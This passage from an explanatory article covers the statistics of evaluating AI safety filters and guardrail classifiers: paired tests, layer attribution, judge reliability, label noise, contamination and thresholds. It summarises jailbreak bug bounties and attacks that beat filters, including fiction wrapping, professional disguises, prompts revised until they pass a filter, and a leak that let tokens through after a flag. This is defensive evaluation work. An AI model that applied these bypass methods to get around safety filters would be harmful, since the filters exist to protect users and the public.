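Replay also misses faults in how the operator installed the filter. During a bug bounty for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the apparent jailbreak to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier's verdicts were right, so a replay would have counted those answers as blocked. A sensible plan is to estimate the effect by replay, then run a smaller set of prompts through the live system to check that it blocks what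 the filter flags.

### Confidence intervals and McNemar's test

A paired result depends on the prompts whose outcome changes. Let *n* be the number of prompts, *b* the number that are unsafe with the filter off and safe with it on, and *c* the number that change the other way. The absolute reduction is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

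In the worked example, *b* is 60, *c* is 0 and *n* is 1,000, so the standard error is 0.75 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 to 7.5 points. The relative reduction depends only on the 120 unsafe answers. The filter stopped 60 of them, so the interval is roughly 41% to 59%.

If the tester had used one set of 1,000 prompts with the filter off and a different set with it on, the interval for the absolute reduction would run from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take nearly three times as many prompts in each condition. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar difference for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, where an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

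The simple formula is unreliable in small tests. If a filter stops no unsafe outputs on 50 prompts, *b* and *c* are both zero, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 50 prompts can't prove that the filter never helps. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval for small paired tests with yes-or-no outcomes. It adds one to *b*, one to *c* and two to *n* before applying the formula, which gives a more believable margin of about 5 points here.

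McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the changes. It uses only the prompts whose outcomes differed between the two conditions. If the filter had no effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and is too cautious. The mid-p version takes the exact two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The mid-p test never exceeded the limit. The exact test's false alarm rate rarely got much above 3%, even with 100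 pairs, so it misses real effects that the mid-p test would find. In one of the paper's medical examples, eight patients changed, seven of them in the same direction. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039.

McNemar's test adds little when a tester replays outputs through a filter that can only block, because every change has to be an improvement. A single blocked unsafe answer proves that the filter reduced unsafe outputs, but the tester still has to measure by how much. The test is more useful with newly generated outputs, or for comparing two filters on the same prompts. Suppose Filter A stops 60 of the 120 unsafe answers and Filter B stops 66, with 50 stopped by both. Then A alone stops 10 and B alone stops 16. The mid-p value for a 16–10 split is about 0.25, which is weak evidence that B is better.

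The precision of all these estimates depends mainly on how many unsafe answers the model gives with the filter off. If a model answers 1% of harmful prompts unsafely, a test with 1,000 prompts produces 10 unsafe answers for the filter to stop. If the filter stops 5 of them, the true relative reduction could plausibly be between 24% and 76%. When a model rarely answers unsafely, testers therefore need either a very large set of prompts or a set that gets past the model's refusals, such as jailbreaks.

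These intervals also don't account for errors in the judge's labels. Arawjo found that significance tests on a model judge's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo recommends correcting the scores with a smaller set of human labels.

### Which layer gets the credit?

Many systems have an input filter, an output filter and a model trained to refuse, and all three may be able to stop the same request. A filter's share of refusals can therefore overstate how much it reduces unsafe outputs. In the worked example, the input filter blocks 900 prompts and the model refuses 40 of the remaining 100. The filter issues 96% of the refusals, but removing it would raise the unsafe-output rate only from 6% to 12%.

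Zhang and colleagues counted refusals this way for WildGuard and found that the filter's share of refusals depended heavily on the form in which it received the request. When it read disguised requests as the attacker had sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the filter's share was 41% to 45%. Its share was 99% when the tester gave it the plain request instead, and zero when the attacker put the request into an image, which WildGuard can't read.

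The total number of refusals can hide these differences. In one of their image tests, a system with a filter that reads images refused 100 of 100 requests, and the same model with a text-only filter refused 91. The image-reading filter blocked 99 of the requests in its test, while the text-only filter blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. Counting refusals by source is easy and would have revealed this, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of refusals from a filter doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

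The tester finds out what a layer prevents by removing it, leaving the others in place and measuring the unsafe-output rate again. Suppose the model in the worked example would answer all 1,000 prompts unsafely without refusal training, and the operator adds an output filter that catches three-quarters of the unsafe answers reaching it.

| Layers in place | Unsafe outputs per 1,000 prompts | Marginal effect of the missing layer |
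|---|---|---|
| All three | 15 | |
| No input filter | 30 | 1.5 points |
| No output filter | 60 | 4.5 points |
| No refusal training | 25 | 1.0 point |

The three marginal effects add up to 7 points, but together the layers lower the unsafe-output rate by 98.5 points. Most of the requests would be stopped by at least two of the layers, so removing any single one makes little difference. If an operator concluded from the table that refusal training hardly matters and removed both it and the input filter, unsafe outputs would rise from 15 to 250.

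The order in which a tester adds the layers matters for the same reason. The input filter would stop 900 unsafe outputs if added first, 60 if added after refusal training and 15 if added last. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a layer's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, the input filter accounts for about 353 of the 985 prevented outputs, refusal training for 340 and the output filter for about 293. These figures do add up, but an operator deciding whether to keep paying for a layer needs to know how many more unsafe outputs there would be if only that layer were removed.

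A tester who saves the outputs needs only two runs to fill in the whole table, one on the normal model and one on a version without refusal training. The tester can then apply the filters in any combination. Usually only the developer has the second model. An outside customer can still measure both filters but has to treat the model's refusals as fixed.

### One defence, two baselines

Anthropic had a model without refusal training and used it in two tests of Constitutional Classifiers. For the larger test, Sharma and colleagues built jailbreak attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons by combining known attack strategies, new ones from internal testing, and ways of disguising text. They first ran the attempts on the model without refusal training and discarded those that failed to get a harmful answer. The final test used 5,681 attempts built from techniques that had not been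 used to vary the classifiers' training data.

The guarded model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, it refused 14% of the attempts, so 86% succeeded. With input and output classifiers added, the system refused over 95%, so fewer than 5% succeeded. The classifiers therefore cut the success rate by more than 81 percentage points, a relative reduction of more than 94%.

This is strong evidence of a large effect on this type of attack, but the error bars may be too narrow. Sharma and colleagues calculated them as if the attempts were independent, which gives a margin of about 0.6 points for a rate near 95% and 5,681 attempts. But all the attempts target the same ten questions, and many share the same building blocks. Questions can differ a lot in difficulty. In the company's earlier bug bounty, four of the submitted jailbreaks worked on the hardest of ten questions, and more than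 30 worked on the easiest. Testing ten other questions could therefore change the result by more than 0.6 points.

The second test used a random 10% of the prompts that people had written during that bug bounty, when they were trying to get past an earlier prototype of the classifiers. As in the company's later tests, success meant at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. Sharma and colleagues added the layers one at a time:

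| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers reduced successful attacks by 13.5 percentage points in the bug bounty sample and by at least 81 in the larger test, but the relative reductions were close, at about 96% and more than 94%. Most of the gap in percentage points comes from the choice of prompts. Even without safeguards, 84% of the bug bounty attempts failed. Sharma and colleagues think this was because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter. The researchers had removed such attempts from the larger test in advance. The prototype was also far too strict for a company to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

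The input classifier gave a reduction of 12 points and the output classifier 1.5, but the output classifier came last, when only 2% of attacks were left to stop. Without a run that used the output classifier alone, we can't tell how much of the 12-point reduction it could have achieved by itself. Refusal training looks weak because the testers wrote prompts to get around it.

### The same filter on five models

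A medical benchmark shows how much a filter's effect depends on the model behind it. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. About 40% are disguised as professional requests, such as asking for help with a toxicology report. The researchers placed several filters in front of five small open models, passed each query to the model only if the filter allowed it, and had another model judge the whole system's output.

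OpenAI's moderation service, a general-purpose filter, flagged 506 of the 1,100 queries, a recall of 46%. The same flags had very different effects on the five models:

| Guarded model | Unsafe rate, filter off | Unsafe rate, filter on | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11% |
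| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 45% |

If the filter's misses were unrelated to the models' failures, the filter would cut every model's unsafe outputs by about 46% in relative terms. The reductions for the two least safe models are close to that. The other models show smaller reductions because they already refuse most of what the filter can recognise, and the queries they answer unsafely are mostly ones the filter also misses. The professional disguises are a likely reason for this overlap. Li and colleagues suspect that the filter's training didn't cover these disguises well, and the disguises may also get past a fairly cautious model.

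On the Llama model, the filter had no measurable benefit and made the guidance in its responses worse. Li and colleagues also scored whether each response gave safe and useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor along with a general safety principle. The model scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own and 50.8 with the filter, because the filter replaced many of its careful refusals with bare block messages. A stronger filter, Meta's Llama Guard, flagged 98.6% of the queries and cut the unsafe rate to 0.1% on all but one of the models, where it reached zero. On the Llama model, this filter improved safety by 1.5 points but cut the guidance score to 1.3.

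The smallest of these differences may be unreliable. The judge agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 200 responses, so its mistakes could outnumber the unsafe answers of a model that gives them 1.6% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about another filter, ShieldGemma, reporting a recall of 98.5% but counting 1,044 blocked queries, or 95%. Neither problem is big enough to explain the difference between an 11% relative reduction on Qwen and 41% on Mistral.

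### Whole pipelines against known jailbreaks

Researchers who invent jailbreaks often test them on a model without any filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested published jailbreaks against a full pipeline, with one filter before the model and another after it. They gathered 417 harmful prompts from existing test sets and matched each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then tried ten jailbreak techniques on seven models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o, with six filters.

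Nearly every attack technique triggered at least one of the six filters. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice, which is probably right. But one of the filters, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt in a separate check, so its detections don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, let through fewer than 10% of the attack prompts in every combination reported, while flagging 14% of harmless prompts. An operator with a different filter could do much worse, since the six filters let through an average of between 3% and 49% of attack prompts, depending on the model and the technique.

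Xin and colleagues count a harmful prompt as passed if neither the input check nor the output check flags it, even if the model refused, so their pass rates don't measure how often the system produces unsafe outputs. One technique, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded against GPT-4o only 5% of the time without a filter, but its pass rate with OpenAI's moderation service was 26%. Most of the prompts that passed would have failed to get an unsafe output anyway, so the higher figure doesn't mean the filter made the system less safe.

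For some combinations, the paper also breaks down the input check's results by whether the attack worked, which is enough to calculate a marginal effect. One technique, which rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside another task, succeeded about 85% of the time on the Mistral model without a filter. OpenAI's service flagged 34% of the prompts at the input stage, and 53% passed the check and succeeded, a reduction of 32 points. With Llama Guard, only 10% passed and succeeded, a reduction of 74 points. The output check would lower both success rates further.

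Researchers had designed all of these attacks to beat the model, not the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues used an automated attack that keeps revising its prompt until it gets a harmful answer. It succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter and 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation service in place. They then changed the attack to keep revising until the answer also got past the filter, which raised its success rate to 88.3%. The filter therefore lowered the success rate by 69 percentage points against the original attack and by 9 against the revised one.

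## Who decides which outputs are unsafe, and how reliable are the test sets?

Whoever writes the policy decides which outputs count as unsafe, and the judge applies that policy to each output. Every recall figure and unsafe-output rate depends on the policy, the judge, and the prompts the tester chose.

### From a written policy to a label

A usable policy defines its terms and has rules for hard cases, because one that only bans "dangerous instructions" leaves most of the decisions to whoever applies it. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy that follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Under this policy, the judge labels only the answer and uses the prompt as context. It allows general information that anyone could find with a search engine. In doubtful cases the judge assumes good intentions, except where the content may involve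 child sexual exploitation.

Several annotators then label the same items independently, and the tester measures how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most items are harmless, because people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and each marks 100 as unsafe, but only 70 items are marked unsafe by both. They agree on 94% of all items, but would agree on about 82% if each had marked 100 at random. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. That counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale, even though each annotator marked as safe 30 of the 100 items the other marked as unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues' three annotators had a kappa of 0.786 on answers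 to a range of jailbreaks.

Someone has to settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used models to reduce this work. They merged nine public datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 items called GuardZoo, and had three models from different companies relabel everything. When all three agreed on both the verdict and the type of harm, as they did for 20,133 items, the researchers kept the label. People decided the other 12,327. The paper calls the benchmark "human-annotated", but people looked at only 38% of it in this process, so any mistake that all three models made is still there.

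Human labels can also be unreliable. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists annotators' cultural backgrounds, their interpretations of the policy and fatigue as influences that guidelines and quality checks don't remove. Suleymanov and colleagues sampled two widely used test sets, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, to estimate how many labels are wrong. Three auditors rechecked the sampled items on which the researchers' own system disagreed with the published label. They unanimously reversed 14.67% of the sampled BeaverTails labels and 14.44% of the sampled ToxicChat labels. If the auditors were right, a perfect filter would score about 85% on these samples.

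Some of those reversals probably occurred because the auditors applied a different policy from the original annotators. The audit would also have missed any wrong label that matched the system's output. Either way, a difference of two or three points between filters on these test sets means very little. *Protect* (2025) reports a higher figure for another collection, with about 21% of labels changed, but this is weaker evidence because a model made the corrections.

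### One filter under two policies

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar picks a lock, and the model writes one accurate enough to follow. Under the MLCommons-based policy, crimes in a story are acceptable if they serve the narrative and don't encourage real harm, so the scene is probably safe. Suleymanov and colleagues also print a second set of judging instructions, under which a complete method for doing something harmful counts against the answer wherever it appears, including in fiction. A company that sells writing software might reasonably prefer the first policy and a school the second.

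An invented test set contains 1,000 answers, of which 100 are plainly unsafe, 50 are scenes like this one and 850 are harmless. A filter flags 90 of the unsafe answers, 10 of the scenes and 9 of the harmless answers.

| | Scenes count as safe | Scenes count as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the test | 100 | 150 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 90 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 2.1% | 1.1% |

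The filter flags the same 109 answers in both columns.

Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba, has a separate "controversial" label for cases like this. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran a small version of it on 23,539 posts from a Polish social network, some of which moderators had banned. It labelled 10,548 of them controversial. The researchers scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1. Counting controversial posts as unsafe rather than safe raised F1 from 0.263 to 0.623, but also raised the false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

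The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average score based on the better of two settings for each benchmark. An operator has to pick one setting before the traffic arrives, and would probably do worse than that average.

Some test sets contain borderline labels. One in the Aegis family marks some prompts "needs caution", and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts all of these as harmful. The policy a filter learned in training may also differ from the one used in the test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults that the policy explicitly prohibits, while Llama 4 flagged them. These count as misses under Bluesky's policy, even if Llama Guard performs well under its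 own definitions.

### When the judge is a model

A large test produces more outputs than people can label, so testers often use a language model as the judge and check it against human labels on a sample. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. Suleymanov and colleagues tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B as a judge on 850 human-labelled answers, 345 of them harmful. With a general judging prompt, it caught 79% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. With the MLCommons policy, which the human annotators had also used, it caught 89% and wrongly flagged 10%.

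Even the better judge could badly distort a paired test. In the earlier worked example, the model refuses 880 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers 120 unsafely, and the filter stops 60 of the 120 unsafe answers. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of unsafe answers and mislabels 10% of refusals as unsafe. With the filter off, it counts 108 unsafe answers and 88 refusals as unsafe, a total of 196. With the filter on, 60 unsafe answers and 40 refusals get through, and the judge counts 54 and 4 of them as unsafe, a total of 58. The measured unsafe-output rate falls by 70%, although the true reduction is 50%, because the filter also blocks most of the refusals that the judge would have mislabelled. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them.

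A worse mistake is to use one classifier as both filter and judge. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of the 120 unsafe answers. With the filter off, it counts 90 as unsafe. When the filter is turned on, it blocks those same 90 and then counts zero, so the filter appears perfect. An accurate independent judge would find 30 unsafe answers still getting through.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used the same classifier to filter responses and to evaluate them, and acknowledges that the filter and the metrics share its blind spots. On 50 jailbreak prompts, the classifier flagged 98% of responses as harmful without a filter and 90% with its own filter on, even though that filter replaced every answer scoring 0.5 or more with a stock refusal. If the evaluation used the same cut-off, the responses still flagged as harmful must all have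 been stock refusals. The classifier reads the prompt as well as the response, so the jailbreak prompts probably raised the scores. Using one classifier for both tasks therefore seems to have hidden most of the filter's benefit.

### Grading answers against a rubric

A yes-or-no label treats a vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions as equally unsafe. When Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, it wanted to know whether a jailbreak would give a non-expert detailed help, so Sharma and colleagues graded each answer on how much it revealed:

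1. A model without refusal training answered each of the ten harmful questions.
2. From these answers, the researchers generated a rubric for each question, listing the key information that the answers usually contained.
3. A model grader awarded points for each rubric item that it found in a tester's jailbroken answer.
4. The researchers compared the total with the average score of the unguarded model's answers. An answer with at least half that score counted as harmful, so if the unguarded answers averaged 8 points, a jailbroken answer needed 4.

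Scoring answers, rather than labelling them yes or no, also let Sharma and colleagues change the standard for success afterwards. Testers in the bug bounty submitted 113 reports, and nine of these succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. When an answer needed as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

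Testers soon found ways to score points without getting much dangerous help. Some asked for very long answers, which matched more rubric items. Others reworded the questions until they sounded harmless and got back related but less useful material. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was a weaker point than the classifiers. They also found that the rubrics did not reliably separate ordinary knowledge from information that would really help an attacker, which could cause errors in both directions.

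The later automated test defined a "successful jailbreak" somewhat differently from the bug bounty. A model first decoded any disguised text, and refusals could not count as successes. For an answer to count, the final grader had to confirm that it addressed the original question and covered at least two harmful topics and at least a quarter of those in the unguarded answers.

### Test items in the training data

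A filter can score well on a test because the test's answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The clearest 2026 case is a Polish safety classifier built by Górski and colleagues. It reached an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard, a respected benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The team then found 899 of the 900 test items in the classifier's training data and discarded the score. PL-Guard's careful labels had made it attractive as training material, and nobody had noticed the overlap until the team checked.

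On another Polish test set, with no overlap, the same classifier had an F1 of 0.562 and wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless items. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole difference, because much of the second set is machine-translated and its labels are noisier.

A smaller overlap between training and test data may barely change a filter's score. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) found in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that at least 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set overlapped with the training data of their Russian and English filter. Removing those prompts lowered F1 only from 0.82 to 0.809. Their most impressive result, that the filter caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions), needs more caution because at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with the training data.

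The simplest check for overlap between training and test data looks for identical text, so it misses paraphrases and translations. Oblakov and colleagues compared texts only within each language, although their English and Russian injection sets are translations of the same items. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a check that uses numerical representations of texts to compare their meaning. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more.

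Outsiders can seldom run either check on someone else's filter. Górski and colleagues could audit their own training data but not that of the filters they compared against. *Gate AI* (2026) argues that popular public sets of prompt injections are almost certainly in the pretraining data of every modern detector built on a language model. Keeping some test items private is safer. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 requests and 156 responses before development and ran them only once, after the model was final.

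### Ten guardrail models on public and novel prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten openly available classifiers, often called guardrail models, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points.

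The two groups differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as in novelty. By the study's totals, the public group contains 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new group contains 135 harmful and only 10 harmless ones. A classifier that lets almost everything through will score far better on the public group for that reason alone. We can use the study's figures to work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

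| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Llama Guard's reported 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public group and a similar share in the new group. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about half in both groups.

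Young suggests contamination as a possible cause of the gaps but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind, since most public ones ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones have a plausible professional setting. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A reasonable policy might allow that question, so some of the "misses" may be disagreements about policy. The results are also limited because Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and because 145 prompts leave a margin of error of about 8 points.

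Mo and colleagues' results support the broader worry about generalisation. They trained several guardrail models on part of GuardZoo, then tested them on unused items from the same sources and on two held-back sources. On the familiar sources, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3% and Llama Guard 3 8B had 90.5%. On the held-back sources, Qwen3Guard fell to 36.9% and Llama Guard to 66.1%. F1 usually falls when a test contains fewer unsafe items, which may explain part of both drops, but it can't explain why two models with nearly equal scores on the familiar sources were 29 points apart on the held-back ones. A buyer couldn't have told from the familiar-source scores that Llama Guard would do better on the held-back sources.

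### What the test sets contain and leave out

A test set with too few harmless items can reward a useless filter. Górski and colleagues' main benchmark, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 harmful Polish prompts, 97% of which fall under crime. A classifier that answers "crime" to every input scores an F1 of 0.910 there when the researchers pool all the categories. Their own classifier scored 0.927. When they used this benchmark to set thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. They had to add ordinary text to get a usable setting, and then the classifier caught fewer attacks. (Some test sets go the other way and consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, to measure over-blocking.)

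If most of the harmful prompts in a test set are blunt requests that any classifier would catch, every filter will have high recall and the test won't distinguish good filters from bad ones. Recall on a set made up mostly of elaborate jailbreaks may be far lower than it would be on ordinary users' requests. An average over both kinds depends mainly on how many of each the tester included, so reporting results for each kind separately is more useful.

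Scores from different benchmarks aren't always independent evidence. For example, the SafeRLHF test set draws on the same pool of prompts as BeaverTails, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

A test translated from English misses some failures that depend on how people write in the other language. Russian speakers, for example, sometimes type with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet, which produces gibberish that a translated test would not contain. Oblakov and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in clean text, but 26.2% of those typed in the wrong layout.

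Few of these tests include long conversations. Young, Abdulkadir, and Oblakov and colleagues all tested one turn at a time, so their results give little evidence of how filters handle a request that a user builds up over twenty messages. The tests also cover agents' actions less than chat. GuardZoo includes records of agents at work, but its three agent-focused datasets supply only about 8% of its items. What counts as unsafe also differs for agents. As Mo and colleagues point out, an agent that deletes emails without permission has done something unsafe, even if nothing it wrote breaks a content policy.

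### Questions to ask about a published score

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, recommend reporting every evaluation score with its source of evidence, configuration, sample size, denominator, model and timestamp. Few published filter scores come with all of that. *Gate AI* surveyed the published results of competing detectors and found that they mostly consist of F1 and recall, with the false-positive rate given least often. A reader should ask for both error rates and then put these questions to the publisher:

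- Which written policy defined "unsafe", and how did the tester count borderline items?
- Who or what was the judge, how often did it agree with people, and was it independent of the filter? Grynets and colleagues use model judges to decide what to examine first, and don't accept their verdicts as proof that an output is correct.
- Where did the prompts come from, and could the filter have seen them in training? A private test set is more convincing, provided its author has no stake in the result.
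- How many unsafe and how many harmless items did the test contain? One guardrail test in Grynets and colleagues' study has 29 cases, too few to rule out an error rate of nearly 10% even with a perfect score.
- When did the test take place, and has the policy changed since then, as Anthropic's did on vulnerability research?
- Which version of the filter did the tester run, at what threshold and with what software? Young found that the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template. Oblakov and colleagues ran their own filter on responses through two test programs and got F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.671.

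## How many harmless requests does the filter block?

Making a filter less strict reduces the number of harmless requests it blocks, but also causes it to miss more unsafe ones. A false-positive rate is therefore informative only when reported with the recall at the same threshold.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows an invented classifier at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
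|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 72% | 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 99% | 8% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. A perfect classifier's curve runs up the left edge and along the top. A classifier that guesses at random gives a diagonal line, because it flags the same share of unsafe items as of harmless ones. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve. Retraining the classifier produces a new curve, which may be higher than the old one in some places and lower in others.

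In August, Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. It illustrated the change as a boundary moving towards the harmful end of a scale, and said the classifier had also become better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary alone would let more harmful queries through, while a better classifier could cut fallbacks without doing so. Anthropic's announcement gives no recall figure for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier.

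The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of it, equals the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random harmless one. It is a poor guide to how well a filter works, because false-positive rates from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, but most thresholds that a busy service could tolerate are in that range. Two classifiers can have the same area even if one catches far more unsafe items at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes the difference visible.

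Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless text. To estimate the rate to within about 20% of its value, a tester needs roughly 100 false positives. That takes about 100,000 harmless items if the rate is 0.1%, and a million if it is 0.01%. Young's comparison of ten guardrail models used 510 harmless prompts, so a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would most likely have flagged none of them.

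Running two classifiers in sequence eases the trade-off between catching attacks and blocking harmless requests, because the system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. If the first escalates 10% of harmless traffic and the second flags 1% of that, the system blocks 0.1% of harmless traffic. But attacks that the first classifier misses never reach the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in one of their systems low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test data. About 10% of traffic then went to the second classifier. This escalation used computing time but didn't interrupt anyone.

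### Accuracy, F1 and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly, is almost useless when unsafe items are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is unsafe, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The invented classifier at a threshold of 0.80 catches 90% of the unsafe exchanges but is only 99.90% accurate, because it flags more harmless exchanges than unsafe ones.

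F1 does penalise a filter that never flags anything, but it depends on the mix of items in the test and can give the same score to filters that would behave very differently in use. On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless items, a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has an F1 of 0.947, and so does a filter with 97% recall and a false-positive rate of 7.9%. In 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them unsafe, the second filter would catch 70 more unsafe exchanges than the first but block about 780,000 more harmless ones.

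A fairer comparison fixes the false-positive rate that the operator can accept, sets each filter's threshold to match it, and then compares recall. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the exchange classifier with the older pair of classifiers. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot. Neither system could then look more robust merely by refusing more ordinary conversations. (Some WildChat conversations are unsafe, so the true false-positive rate was probably a little below 0.1%.)

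*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows that a guard's F1 score can be a poor guide to its recall at a low false-positive rate. Na compared a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict with ResponseGuard, Na's own classifier, which gives a score immediately. On tests of harmful responses, their average F1 scores were nearly equal, at 76.6% for the reasoning guard and 77.3% for ResponseGuard. But when Na limited the false-positive rate to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

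The reasoning guard had almost no usable thresholds, because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Once it has finished reasoning, it assigns full confidence to nearly every verdict, including wrong ones. Suppose it gives 10% of harmless items a score of exactly one, and an operator can block at most 1% of harmless items. A threshold of one would block too many, and any higher threshold would block nothing. To block anything within the limit, the operator would have to block a random tenth of the items that score one, which also cuts recall by 90%.

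Na tested one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and the paper doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% limit, so the result is weak evidence that ResponseGuard is better at strict settings or that all reasoning guards have this fault. However, Na cites earlier work by Chegini and colleagues that found a similar loss in other reasoning models. A buyer who plans to run a reasoning guard at a low false-positive rate should ask for its recall at that rate.

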